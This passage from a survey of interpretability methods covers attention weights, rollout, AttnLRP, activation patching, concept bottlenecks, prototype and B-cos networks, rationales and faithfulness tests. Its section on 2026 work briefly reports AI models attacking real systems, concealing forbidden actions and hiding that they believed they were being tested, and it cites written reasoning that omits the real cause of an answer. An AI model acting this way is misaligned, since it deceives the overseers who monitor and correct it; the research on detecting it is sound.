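In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set chosen attention weights to zero instead of rearranging them, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. This is a lower standard, because attention only has to rank the inputs to its own layer correctly, whatever earlier layers have mixed into them. Removing the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in 84 to 90 percent of the test texts, depending on the data set, neither removal changed the decision. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences in a document may each be enough to classify it, which is the problem of substitutes again.

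Serrano and Smith removed attention weights one after another in ranked order, highest first, until the model's decision changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. Ranking by attention weight took fewer removals than a random order, but ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight often took fewer still. In 10 of 16 models, the gradient ranking took fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the texts. They conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

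Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A network learns the parameters that produce its attention weights together with its other parameters. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also rejected the requirement that an explanation be the only one possible. The average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces it to a single number, so many sets of weights will give the same result.

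Their own adversary was a complete network, trained to minimise

(difference from the original predictions) − λ × (difference from the original attention weights),

where λ sets how strongly training pushes the weights apart. This adversary succeeded too. On four data sets, it matched the original network's accuracy to within 0.01 while its weights differed by 0.4 to 0.5 on a scale that ends at 0.69. The differences were less extreme than with hand-replaced weights, but the possibility that Jain and Wallace had raised was real.

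Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the weights contained useful information. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately and combines the words using fixed weights. The table gives F1 scores, which measure accuracy, with 1 being perfect.

| Network and attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Whole film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
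| Original network, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word network, weights from the original | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word network, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the original network's weights than with weights it learned itself, and on three of the four data sets the adversary's weights were much worse, so the original network's weights are not arbitrary. On two sets of news articles, though, the original network did almost as well with equal weights as with learned ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those data sets because attention cannot explain much where it hardly improves the network's performance.

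The word-by-word test measures whether the weights pick out words that are useful for the task, not whether the original network relied on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that their adversaries are a reason for caution for anyone who wants one faithful interpretation from attention. They are right that an explanation can be informative without being the only one. However, Jain and Wallace's stricter requirement, that a model should highlight all the plausible explanations, is better for debugging because a network may be able to substitute one shortcut for another.

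### Following attention through many layers

The networks in this dispute had one or two attention layers, whereas a transformer has dozens, each with several sets of attention weights called heads. By the later layers, every token's vector already contains information from other tokens. Each layer also adds the attention output to the token's existing vector through a residual connection, so the token keeps much of its earlier content even if its attention weight on itself is zero.

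Attention rollout accounts for both residual connections and attention across successive layers. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) replace each layer's attention matrix A with 0.5A + 0.5I, where the identity matrix I represents the residual connection, and then multiply the matrices of successive layers. As *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains, this multiplies the weights along each path from an input token to a position in a later layer and adds up the products.

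In an example with two tokens and two layers, token 1's first-layer attention weights are 0.2 on itself and 0.8 on token 2, while token 2 attends only to itself. In the second layer, token 1's weights are 0.9 on itself and 0.1 on token 2. After the adjustment, token 1's weights are (0.6, 0.4) in the first layer and (0.95, 0.05) in the second. Token 2's share of token 1's final vector is therefore 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.43, compared with 0.1 in the second layer's heatmap.

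Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout agreed better than raw attention with gradients and with the effect of blanking out words. But rollout uses only the attention weights. It leaves out the value vectors and the layers between attention steps, and it gives the same map whichever class the developer wants to explain.

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) made the map specific to a class. The method computes a relevance for each attention weight by layer-wise relevance propagation and multiplies it by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. It sets negative products to zero, averages over the heads, adds the identity matrix, and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers, as in rollout. Because negative products are set to zero, the map for a class leaves out heads that lower its score and any other evidence against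 it.

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, dispenses with rollout and extends relevance propagation through the attention formula itself. The ordinary rules divide relevance among terms in a sum, but attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, a weight and a value. AttnLRP gives half of the relevance of each product αjvj to the weight and half to the value. The weights' half then passes back through the softmax, the exponential formula that produced them. If zj is the number that entered the softmax for token j, and R(αj) is the relevance of its weight, then

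R(zj) = zj × [R(αj) − αj × (R(α1) + ... + R(αn))].

In the two-token tag example, if both values are 1 and the score is the attention output, the products of weight and value are 0.9 and 0.1. Each product is split equally between its weight and its value, so each receives 0.45 for the sign of disease and 0.05 for the tag. The bracket in the softmax rule is then 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0 for the sign of disease and 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0 for the tag. This is correct, because changing the weights cannot affect the score when the values are equal. But the values keep their relevances of 0.45 and 0.05, so the map still makes the sign of disease look nine times as important as the tag that can substitute for it.

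### Recent comparisons

Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, compared these methods with their own, MACS, on the language model Llama 3.1-8B, using 350 questions whose answers appear in an accompanying passage. For each input token, MACS takes the largest attention weight that any head in each layer gives it from the position predicting the next token. It converts each weight m to 0.8m + 0.2, so that one small weight does not bring the token's score close to zero, and multiplies the results across layers. This gives higher scores to tokens that receive consistent attention. For example, a token with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 in two layers scores 0.36, while a token with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.26.

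The first results column below shows how well each map ranked the words of the correct answer above the rest of the passage. The second compares how far the model's answer stays the same after masking the least important tokens and after masking the most important ones, up to 20 percent of the passage. Higher is better in both. Lan and colleagues measured memory and speed separately, on summaries of news articles.

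| Method | Finding the answer | Masking test | Peak memory, MB | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | – | – | 16,088 | 7.46 |
| Random | 0.113 | −0.006 | – | – |
| Attention rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 | 42,649 | 3.04 |
| AtMan, which suppresses tokens one at a time | 0.315 | 0.055 | 16,253 | 1.66 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 | 24,112 | 3.49 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 | 17,998 | 5.69 |

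Rollout did little better than chance at finding the answer. Lan and colleagues attribute this to the way it sums over all paths, which in a deep model adds up many weak signals from tokens whose vectors have become similar. Rollout also ran out of memory on long inputs, so its averages for memory use and speed cover only the shorter ones.

The masking test is closer to a test of faithfulness, and it shows no clear difference between AttnLRP and MACS, which is surprising because MACS uses only attention weights. Attention evidently contains much information about which tokens matter, and how much of it a method recovers depends on how the method combines the layers. The answer-finding scores are less informative, because a model can answer a question without relying on the passage. They also take each method's best result across the steps of generating an answer, which doesn't help AtMan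 because it produces only one map.

Attention weights also did well as an attribution method in machine translation. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) extracted attribution maps from large translation models and added them to the attention of a smaller student model. If a map captures how words in the source sentence relate to words in the translation, the student should translate better. In translation from German, French and Arabic into English, the largest gains came from attention weights, gradients times activations inside a layer, and value zeroing, which sets a token's value vector to zero and measures the effect. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and plain gradients gave smaller and less consistent gains.

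The test may favour attention because the student receives the maps through its own attention. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another transformer to reproduce each kind of map and found that attention maps were the easiest to learn. How well this transformer reproduced a method's highest values strongly predicted how much the method helped the student. The ranking may therefore depend on both how well each kind of map describes the original model and how easily a transformer can use it.

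Stefani and colleagues found that maps from vision transformers concentrated on small, distinctive details, while those from convolutional networks were more spread out. The explanation methods also differed, which may partly account for the contrast.

### Swapping internal activations

All the methods so far assign importance to parts of the input. To find which internal parts of a network matter, researchers use activation patching. They run the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as an X-ray with a tag and the same X-ray without it. They then repeat one of the runs, replace a single activation h with its value from the other run, and let the later layers continue from there. Writing x for the input that supplies the activation and x′ for the input that receives it,

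effect of h = f(x′ with h taken from x) − f(x′).

This requires a separate run for each activation. For a model with 32 layers and a prompt of 100 tokens, patching the whole vector at every layer and position takes 3,200 runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one run on each input and a single backward pass:

effect of h ≈ [h(x) − h(x′)] · ∂f/∂h, with the gradient taken at x′.

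This applies the first-order approximation behind gradient times input to an internal activation, with the other run as the baseline. The original tag network shows when the approximation fails. Its hidden unit receives z = 1 − x1 − x2 and outputs h = ReLU(z), and the score is 1 − h. At (1,1), z is −1 and h is 0. At (0,0), both are 1.

| Activation swapped | From | Into | True effect | Estimate |
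|---|---|---|---|---|
| h, after the ReLU | (1,1) | (0,0) | 1 | 1 |
| z, before the ReLU | (1,1) | (0,0) | 1 | 2 |
| h, after the ReLU | (0,0) | (1,1) | −1 | −1 |
| z, before the ReLU | (0,0) | (1,1) | −1 | 0 |

The estimates for h are exact because the score is linear in h. The ReLU switches off between the two values of z, so the slope at one end does not describe the whole change. The estimate for z is twice the true effect in one direction and misses it completely in the other. Averaging the slope over the values in between, as integrated gradients does, gives the right answer but requires more backward passes.

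Attention has the same weakness. When one of two tokens has a weight of 0.99, the softmax is nearly flat. Patching in activations that reverse the two weights would lower the larger one by 0.98, but the gradient estimate is a fall of only 0.09. A developer can use attribution patching to choose promising activations and then measure their effects exactly by patching them, but this will miss any activation whose effect is wrongly estimated as zero.

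Like occlusion, exact patching can mislead when either of two features can produce the same output. Suppose separate activations represent the sign of disease and the tag, and later layers combine them as in the tag example. Patching the tag's activation from the run on (1,1) into the run on (0,0) raises the score from 0 to 1, but the reverse patch leaves the score at 1. Patching in both directions shows that the tag is sufficient but not necessary for a score of 1.

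Interventions can explain why a model attends to some tokens more than others, which an attention heatmap does not show. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 questions with two possible answers, all of which it answered correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent. They traced the drop to attention heads that normally find the correct answer. Directions in the model's activations that respond to harm affected these heads' keys, and a direction associated with refusal affected the query. Together they reduced the attention scores on the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal direction alone brought accuracy back to 93 percent.

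Interventions measure real effects, but researchers can still misinterpret them. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, note that feature attribution and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish because it tested many locations without correcting for chance. Patching could produce similar false positives. If a developer tested 3,200 activations on a sample of prompts and accepted every effect with less than a 5 percent probability of arising by chance, about 160 would pass even if none mattered. Meloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is.

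### Work on large language models in late 2026

The largest developers have become less interested in tracing every internal step. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now prioritizes work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

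One reason is that developers have relied on reading models' written reasoning, but models increasingly solve problems without writing their reasoning down. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Another reason is that Anthropic needs to investigate real incidents, including its models' cyberattacks on actual systems and attempts to conceal forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on knowing what the model was representing internally when it acted.

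The newer tools describe internal activity in words rather than assigning importance to each input token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which identifies concepts that a model is ready to put into words even if it never does. The lens averages gradients over many token positions, and *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) reports that very noisy gradients at some positions spoil the average. An improved version from the same report groups similar activations, learns to discard the groups that give poor results, and uses layer-wise relevance propagation for the backward pass. It revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

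Natural language autoencoders describe activations in text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to write the description and another to reconstruct the activation from it. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward faithful explanations, so they checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic uses tools of this kind in monitoring, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

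*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) suggests that a full account of a network's mechanisms may be within reach. It argues that researchers drew the wrong lesson from InceptionV1, an early image network in which almost no units in the last layer had a clear meaning. Many concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same units. Cammarata blames weak tools and flaws in that network's architecture, and reports that with ordinary architectural improvements, 99 to 100 percent of the units in the last layer are easy to interpret. The essay presents this view as a working hypothesis. If it also holds for large language models, researchers could patch and test a model's own units instead of first training a second model to separate the concepts.

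## Networks trained to give their own explanations

Developers can also choose what a network's units will mean before training it. They can train one layer to detect concepts that people have named and give the later layers only that layer's output. Other intrinsic designs compare the input with stored examples, push the weights to resemble the input, or produce a written or highlighted reason along with the answer. Designers often present these explanations as faithful by construction, because the network computes its output from them.

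### Concept bottlenecks

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, graded arthritis in knee X-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. They also identified 200 species of bird using 112 concepts, such as wing colour. One part of the network, g, turns the input into concept values, and another, f, turns these into the score:

ĉ = g(x), score = f(ĉ).

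Each training example needs correct concept labels c1, ..., ck as well as the correct answer y. Joint training minimises the average of

L(f(g(x)), y) + λ × [L(g1(x), c1) + ... + L(gk(x), ck)],

where each L measures an error and λ sets how much the concepts count. Sequential training fits g to the concept labels first and then fits f to g's predictions. Independent training fits f to the correct concept labels, although f will receive g's predictions in use.

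| Network | Error in knee grade (root mean square) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Bottleneck, joint training | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Bottleneck, sequential training | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Bottleneck, independent training | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Standard, also trained to predict the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the knee data. On the bird data, it lowered accuracy by more than six percentage points with sequential or independent training, but joint training avoided most of that loss.

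### Correcting a concept

Suppose a concept bottleneck model with three concepts classifies a healthy patient's chest X-ray as diseased, and the X-ray carries the hospital tag from the earlier example. A developer can calculate each concept's contribution to the score by multiplying the concept's weight by its predicted value.

| Concept | Weight | Predicted value | Contribution | Contribution after correction |
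|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity in the lung | 4 | 0.95 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Enlarged heart | 1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fluid around the lung | 2 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Constant | – | – | −3 | −3 |
| Score | – | – | 1.3 | −2.5 |

Nearly all the evidence comes from the opacity. A radiologist finds no opacity in the image and sets the opacity value to 0. Running f again lowers the score from 1.3 to −2.5 and the probability of disease from 79 to 8 percent. The correction also shows that the fault was in g. If the concept values had all been right and the label wrong, the fault would have been in f or in a list of concepts that left out something important.

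The correction does not explain why g reported an opacity. If every opacity in the training data came with a tag, g may have learned to detect the tag, in which case it will make the same mistake on the next healthy patient who has one. Koh and colleagues note that a network relying on a spurious correlation can still predict concepts accurately when the validation data contain the same correlation. To find out, the developer would have to cover the tag and see whether the 0.95 falls, which is occlusion applied to a concept instead of a label.

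When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections using the correct concept labels, accuracy rose well above that of a standard network. Real users are less reliable than those labels. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which a total of 705 people classified ten items each. One study used legitimate and fraudulent emails, and the other used photographs of two sparrow species. Both bottlenecks used six concepts, and the researchers chose the items so that the network was right on eight out of ten.

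| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

Neither study found a significant overall difference between the groups that saw concepts and the group that saw only the label. Concepts did help with the emails that the network misclassified. People who saw fixed concepts were 68 percent accurate on these emails, compared with 55 percent for those who saw only the label.

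For the sparrows, participants changed 33 percent of the wrongly detected concepts and 5 percent of the correct ones. They were right 88 percent of the time when they changed at least one concept and 79 percent when they changed none. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Without them, the group's accuracy was 86 percent, significantly above that of the label-only group, but this compares the more active members of one group with everyone in the other. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this selection explains the whole gap, because excluding the same kind of participant had no effect for emails. They conclude that bottlenecks help most when the task is hard and the concepts are easy to see.

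Participants left two thirds of the wrong concepts uncorrected, even though they were judging single cases, which is easier than finding a fault in the network.

### Concepts that carry extra information

The contributions in the X-ray table are exact, but the names beside them may be wrong. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) call an explanation causally faithful if it correctly describes a variable's effect on the output, and semantically faithful if the variable's name correctly describes what it contains. A bottleneck guarantees at most causal faithfulness.

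Concept leakage is a failure of the semantic kind. Suppose g gives "enlarged heart" a value of 0.30 for X-rays without a tag and 0.31 for those with one. A label network that computes 100 × (ĉ − 0.30) gets a score of 0 without the tag and 1 with it. A person reading the concept would see an unlikely enlarged heart in both cases. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

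I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the label, c is the concept as a yes or no, and ĉ is its soft value, such as 0.31. If half of the patients are diseased and exactly those have tags, the yes-or-no answer leaves one bit of uncertainty and the soft value leaves none, so the leakage is one bit.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that training g without the final labels does not prevent this. In one experiment, which *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) also describes, a model predicts whether a handwritten digit is odd or even from only the answers to two questions, such as whether it is a 4 and whether it is a 5. If all ten digits are equally common, correct yes-or-no answers allow at most 60 percent accuracy, because they identify two of the digits and leave a 50 percent chance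 of guessing right for the other eight. Soft answers, which are probabilities, contain more information. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the probability of "4" also helps to separate the remaining digits.

Joint training can make leakage worse, because the label error also shapes the concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compared two values of λ. With λ = 0.01, a single concept's value became a very strong predictor of both the label and the other concept, and the distribution of that value resembled the label's more than the concept's own.

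Koh and colleagues also used λ = 0.01 for the birds, so some of the accuracy that joint training recovered may have come from leakage. Sequential training also passes on soft values but brought no gain, which suggests that the improvement came from letting the label error reshape the concepts. The weight was less extreme than it looks, since the loss sums errors over 112 concepts, and only 3.1 percent of the concept predictions were wrong. But even accurate concepts can leak, according to *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025).

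*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026) uses a stricter test, which gives each image the concept labels of another, randomly chosen image and retrains the network. The concepts then carry no information about the image, so a network that relies on their meaning should do no better than chance, which is 10 percent on CIFAR-10. The paper's own design passed. A label-free bottleneck, which gets its concepts from other AI models instead of human labels, leaked strongly because its final layer recovered the class from the soft values.

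Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 closes this channel, and *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* says that such hard bottlenecks cannot leak by definition. They can still rely on a shortcut. In the X-ray case, "opacity" would still be 1 for every patient with a tag after rounding.

Some designers reply that the extra information is useful. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that restricting the label network to the bottleneck can greatly reduce accuracy. Concept embedding models accept this and give each concept a list of numbers instead of one. As Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, describe it, the network learns one list for a concept that is present, ĉ⁺, and another for one that is absent, ĉ⁻, and passes on

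ĉ = p × ĉ⁺ + (1 − p) × ĉ⁻,

where p is the probability that the concept is present. A user corrects a concept by setting p to 0 or 1. Hill and colleagues found that the list for a concept such as "contains vegetables" can also distinguish onions from carrots. Their method searches the lists for such sub-concepts, which people can then name and correct. This turns some of the hidden information into explanation, but whatever the search misses stays hidden and still affects the answer.

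### Prototype networks

A prototype network needs no concept labels. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, which compares parts of an image with parts of training images. Its convolutional layers turn a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of patches, each described by a few hundred numbers. A prototype p is a list of the same length, and each class has ten. The similarity between an image and a prototype depends on the closest patch z:

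similarity = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)], where d is the distance between z and p,

and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The score for a class is a weighted sum of all the similarities. In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow has a similarity of 3.954 to a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. These correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other, so these two prototypes would add 3.954 − 0.724 = 3.23 to the score for "clay-coloured sparrow" and 1.447 − 1.977 = −0.53 to the score for "Brewer's sparrow".

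Training minimises

prediction error + λ1 × (average d² to the nearest prototype of the right class) − λ2 × (average d² to the nearest prototype of any other class).

The second term pulls each image towards a prototype of its own class, and the third pushes it away from prototypes of other classes. Training then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of its class, so that the prototype can be shown as part of a real image. Finally, training adjusts the weights of the last layer.

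The prototypes could help with debugging, because ten pictures per class are few enough to inspect. Matching a hospital tag that appears only on diseased patients' X-rays would reduce the loss very effectively, so a developer might find the tag among the prototypes for "diseased". However, each patch depends on an area of the image larger than its own cell, as in Grad-CAM, so the displayed rectangle may not contain everything that produced the match.

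According to *This looks like what?* (2025), people consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable because its last layer is simple, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. But the network measures similarity as a distance between lists of numbers, and its loss does not require patches with similar numbers to look similar to a person. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people could not predict the similarities. It also describes a 2025 demonstration by Baniecki and Biecek, who made a prototype network represent birds entirely with prototypes of cars.

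Chen and colleagues anticipated part of the objection by using real image patches as prototypes. An earlier prototype network had drawn its prototypes with a decoder, which produced unrealistic natural images. Real patches avoid this problem, but they do not show in what respect the network finds an image similar to a prototype. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a post-hoc explanation of each prototype, such as whether its colour or its texture matters most, although prototypes were supposed to need no further explanation.

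### B-cos networks

B-cos networks change the weighted sum that each unit computes. A B-cos unit, whose weight list w has length 1, computes

B-cos(x; w) = |cos θ|^(B−1) × (w · x),

where θ is the angle between x and w. With B = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum. With a larger B, the output shrinks unless the weights point in nearly the same direction as the input. The loss is an ordinary classification loss with no separate term for the explanation. Training raises the score of the right class, and the easiest way to do that is to align the weights with the inputs that belong to it. *B-cos Networks* (2022) reports that on CIFAR-10 the alignment increased notably as B rose from 1 to 2.5.

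For a given input, the factor |cos θ|^(B−1) is just a number, so each unit multiplies its input by a fixed list of weights. A chain of such layers is therefore one matrix, as *COMIX* (2025) explains:

output = WL(x) × ... × W1(x) × x = W(x) × x.

The matrix W(x) changes with the input, but for each input x the network's output is exactly W(x)x. Multiplying each input feature by its entry in W(x) therefore gives attributions that add up to the score. A ReLU network without biases has the same property, and its attributions are gradient times input. Unlike the matrices of a ReLU network, those of a B-cos network tend to look like the objects the network detects.

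The tag example needs only one such unit, with B = 2 and a weight of 0.71 on each feature. For the sick patient with the tag, (1,1), the weights and the input point in the same direction, so the output is 1.41. Each feature contributes 0.71, so the explanation shows the tag. A unit that used only the sign of disease would output half as much, 0.71, because its weights would be at an angle to the input. The pressure towards alignment therefore makes the explanation clearer, but it also encourages the network to use every feature that accompanies the disease, including the tag.

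The attributions are exact for W(x) at (1,1), but they don't predict how the output changes when the input does. Removing the sign of disease also changes the angle, so the output falls by 0.91, to 0.5, rather than by the 0.71 attributed to that feature. A developer who wants to know the effect of removing a feature still has to remove it and recompute the output.

### Rationales

A rationale is a reason that a network outputs along with its answer, either as a sentence or as highlighted words. Whether it can be faithful depends on where it sits in the computation. Ras and colleagues describe joint training, which adds an explanation error to the prediction error but does not require the explanation to affect the answer. The network may compute the two separately from the same earlier layers. The last row in the table of Koh and colleagues' results shows such a network. It misidentified the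 fewest birds, but changing one of its predicted concepts has no effect on the species it predicts.

Another design makes the answer depend on the rationale. A selector chooses words by giving each word a value mi of 1 or 0, and a predictor receives only the chosen words. Training minimises

L(f(x ⊙ m), y) + λ1 × (m1 + ... + mn) + λ2 × (|m2 − m1| + ... + |mn − mn−1|),

where the second term favours short selections and the third favours unbroken phrases. The predictor cannot use what it does not see, which sounds like a guarantee. But the selector sees everything, and training rewards the two parts for cooperating. With X-rays, a selector could recognise the hospital tag and then highlight the lung for tagged patients and an empty corner for the others. The predictor would only have to answer "diseased" whenever it received a lung. Every highlighted lung would look reasonable to a radiologist,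 although the tag had determined the answer.

Written rationales can fail in the same way. In a 2023 experiment that Madsen and colleagues cite, Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always "(A)". The language models became more likely to choose "(A)", and the reasoning they wrote before answering justified that choice but almost never mentioned the pattern.

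In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) try to prevent hidden cooperation between the captioning model and the classifier by keeping them separate. A frozen vision-language model writes several captions for an image. A program removes class names and broader category terms, and a text classifier, trained with an ordinary classification loss, predicts the label from the captions alone. They contrast this with an earlier design whose classifier also received the image and so could ignore the written explanation.

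Cagliyan and colleagues call their design leakage-free by construction. The classifier does depend on the text, and training it cannot lead the captioner to hide a code in the captions. But a captioner that recognises a species might mention the species' striped breast even when the breast is hidden in the photograph. The guarantee therefore applies only to the step from caption to label, not to how the captioner produced the caption.

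### The cost in accuracy

Newer designs have narrowed the gap that Koh and colleagues found on the bird data, often by letting more information through the bottleneck. Concept embeddings use longer lists of numbers. Hybrid bottlenecks add a side channel, so the label depends on unnamed features z as well as the concepts c, y = f(c, z). In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) still count these as intrinsic, but say they give up some fidelity for better performance.

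More encouragingly, some strict limits reduce accuracy only slightly. The model that Norrenbrock and colleagues start from describes each class with at most five features, and allowing more did not significantly improve accuracy. However, its features have no names chosen in advance, and when they trained it on birds and cars together, some single features responded to both. Splitting these features afterwards separated the birds from the cars perfectly.

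The largest test so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that Madsen and colleagues built. It fills in masked words in blocks of 64 tokens, and just before the output it splits its internal vector h into three parts:

h = k + u + r.

The known part k is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 named concepts. The unknown part u is a weighted sum of vectors for about three times as many unnamed concepts that the model learns, and r is the remainder. The score for a word with output weights w is exactly k · w + u · w + r · w. An automatic system named the concepts and labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with them. In a blind test on 34 concepts, people rated its names 3.98 out of 5 for how well they fitted the associated words, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

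Training minimises the sum of four losses, with adjustable weights:

- the error in predicting masked words;
- the error in predicting which named concepts occur in a passage;
- the distance between u and what the correct named concepts leave unexplained;
- the statistical dependence between k and u.

Early in training, the output layer receives the correct concepts instead of the predicted ones to limit leakage. This protection weakens as predicted concepts gradually replace the correct ones, and by the end of training the model uses only its own predictions.

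Madsen and colleagues report that concepts, including unnamed ones, account for 87.6 percent of the output before instruction training and 89.3 percent after it. If named concepts add 3 to a word's score, unnamed concepts 1.5 and the remainder 0.5, the measure is 4.5 / 5 = 90 percent, although named concepts supply only 60 percent. Removing the remainder would automatically raise the measure to 100 percent, but they kept it because the model performed much worse without it.

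Steerling averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2 and 67.3 percent using 2 to 16 times as much computation. After instruction training, it averaged 33.6 percent on six benchmarks, while five such models averaged between 27.9 and 55.4 percent. The other models were all older and also differed from Steerling in data and design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the concepts on its scores.

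Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computation. They conclude that the module adds a small overhead that stays fixed as models grow. The module's share of the parameters falls from about 89 percent in a model of 10 million parameters to 4 percent in Steerling. They acknowledge that this puts the smallest concept models at a disadvantage and makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is. Training a model of 8 billion parameters in the same way without the module would test their conclusion more directly.

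Developers can also use the concepts to change the model's behaviour, by adding a concept's vector to its internal state. On scales from 0 to 2, this initially scored 1.07 for how strongly the concept appeared in the text and 0.97 for writing quality, compared with 0.91 and 1.59 for naming the concept in the prompt. Adding the vector had no effect at any strength for about a third of the concepts, because the model's training had not included such changes. Further training that included them raised the scores to 1.25 and 1.06, so the concept appeared more strongly than with a prompt, but the writing was still worse.

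## Testing whether an explanation matches the network

Comparing an attribution map with the correct map would test it directly, but the correct map for a trained network is usually unknown. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who knew what was important to the network wouldn't need to estimate it. Outlines that people draw around objects are no substitute because, as Petsiuk and colleagues note, a correct map for a network that recognises cars partly by the road would poorly match a box drawn around the car. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, which change the image, the network or the task and check whether the map behaves as a faithful one should.

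### Deletion and insertion

The deletion and insertion tests, which also served to compare paths for integrated gradients, come from Petsiuk and colleagues and need only the network's output. Both record the probability of the predicted class after each step. Deletion removes the pixels with the highest attributions first, and insertion restores them in the same order, starting from a blurred image. The area under each curve is roughly the average of the recorded values:

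area = (p1 + p2 + ... + pK) / K.

A good map should have a small deletion area and a large insertion area.

In the tag example at (1,1), deleting the sign of disease and then the tag gives scores of 1, 1 and 0, and so does deleting them in the opposite order. If one map favours the disease and another favours the tag, the deletion test therefore can't rank one above the other. The insertion test can't either, since both orders give 0, 1 and 1. Adding a third feature that the network ignores makes the tests more informative.

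| Order of attribution, highest first | Scores during deletion | Deletion area | Scores during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, tag, ignored feature | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
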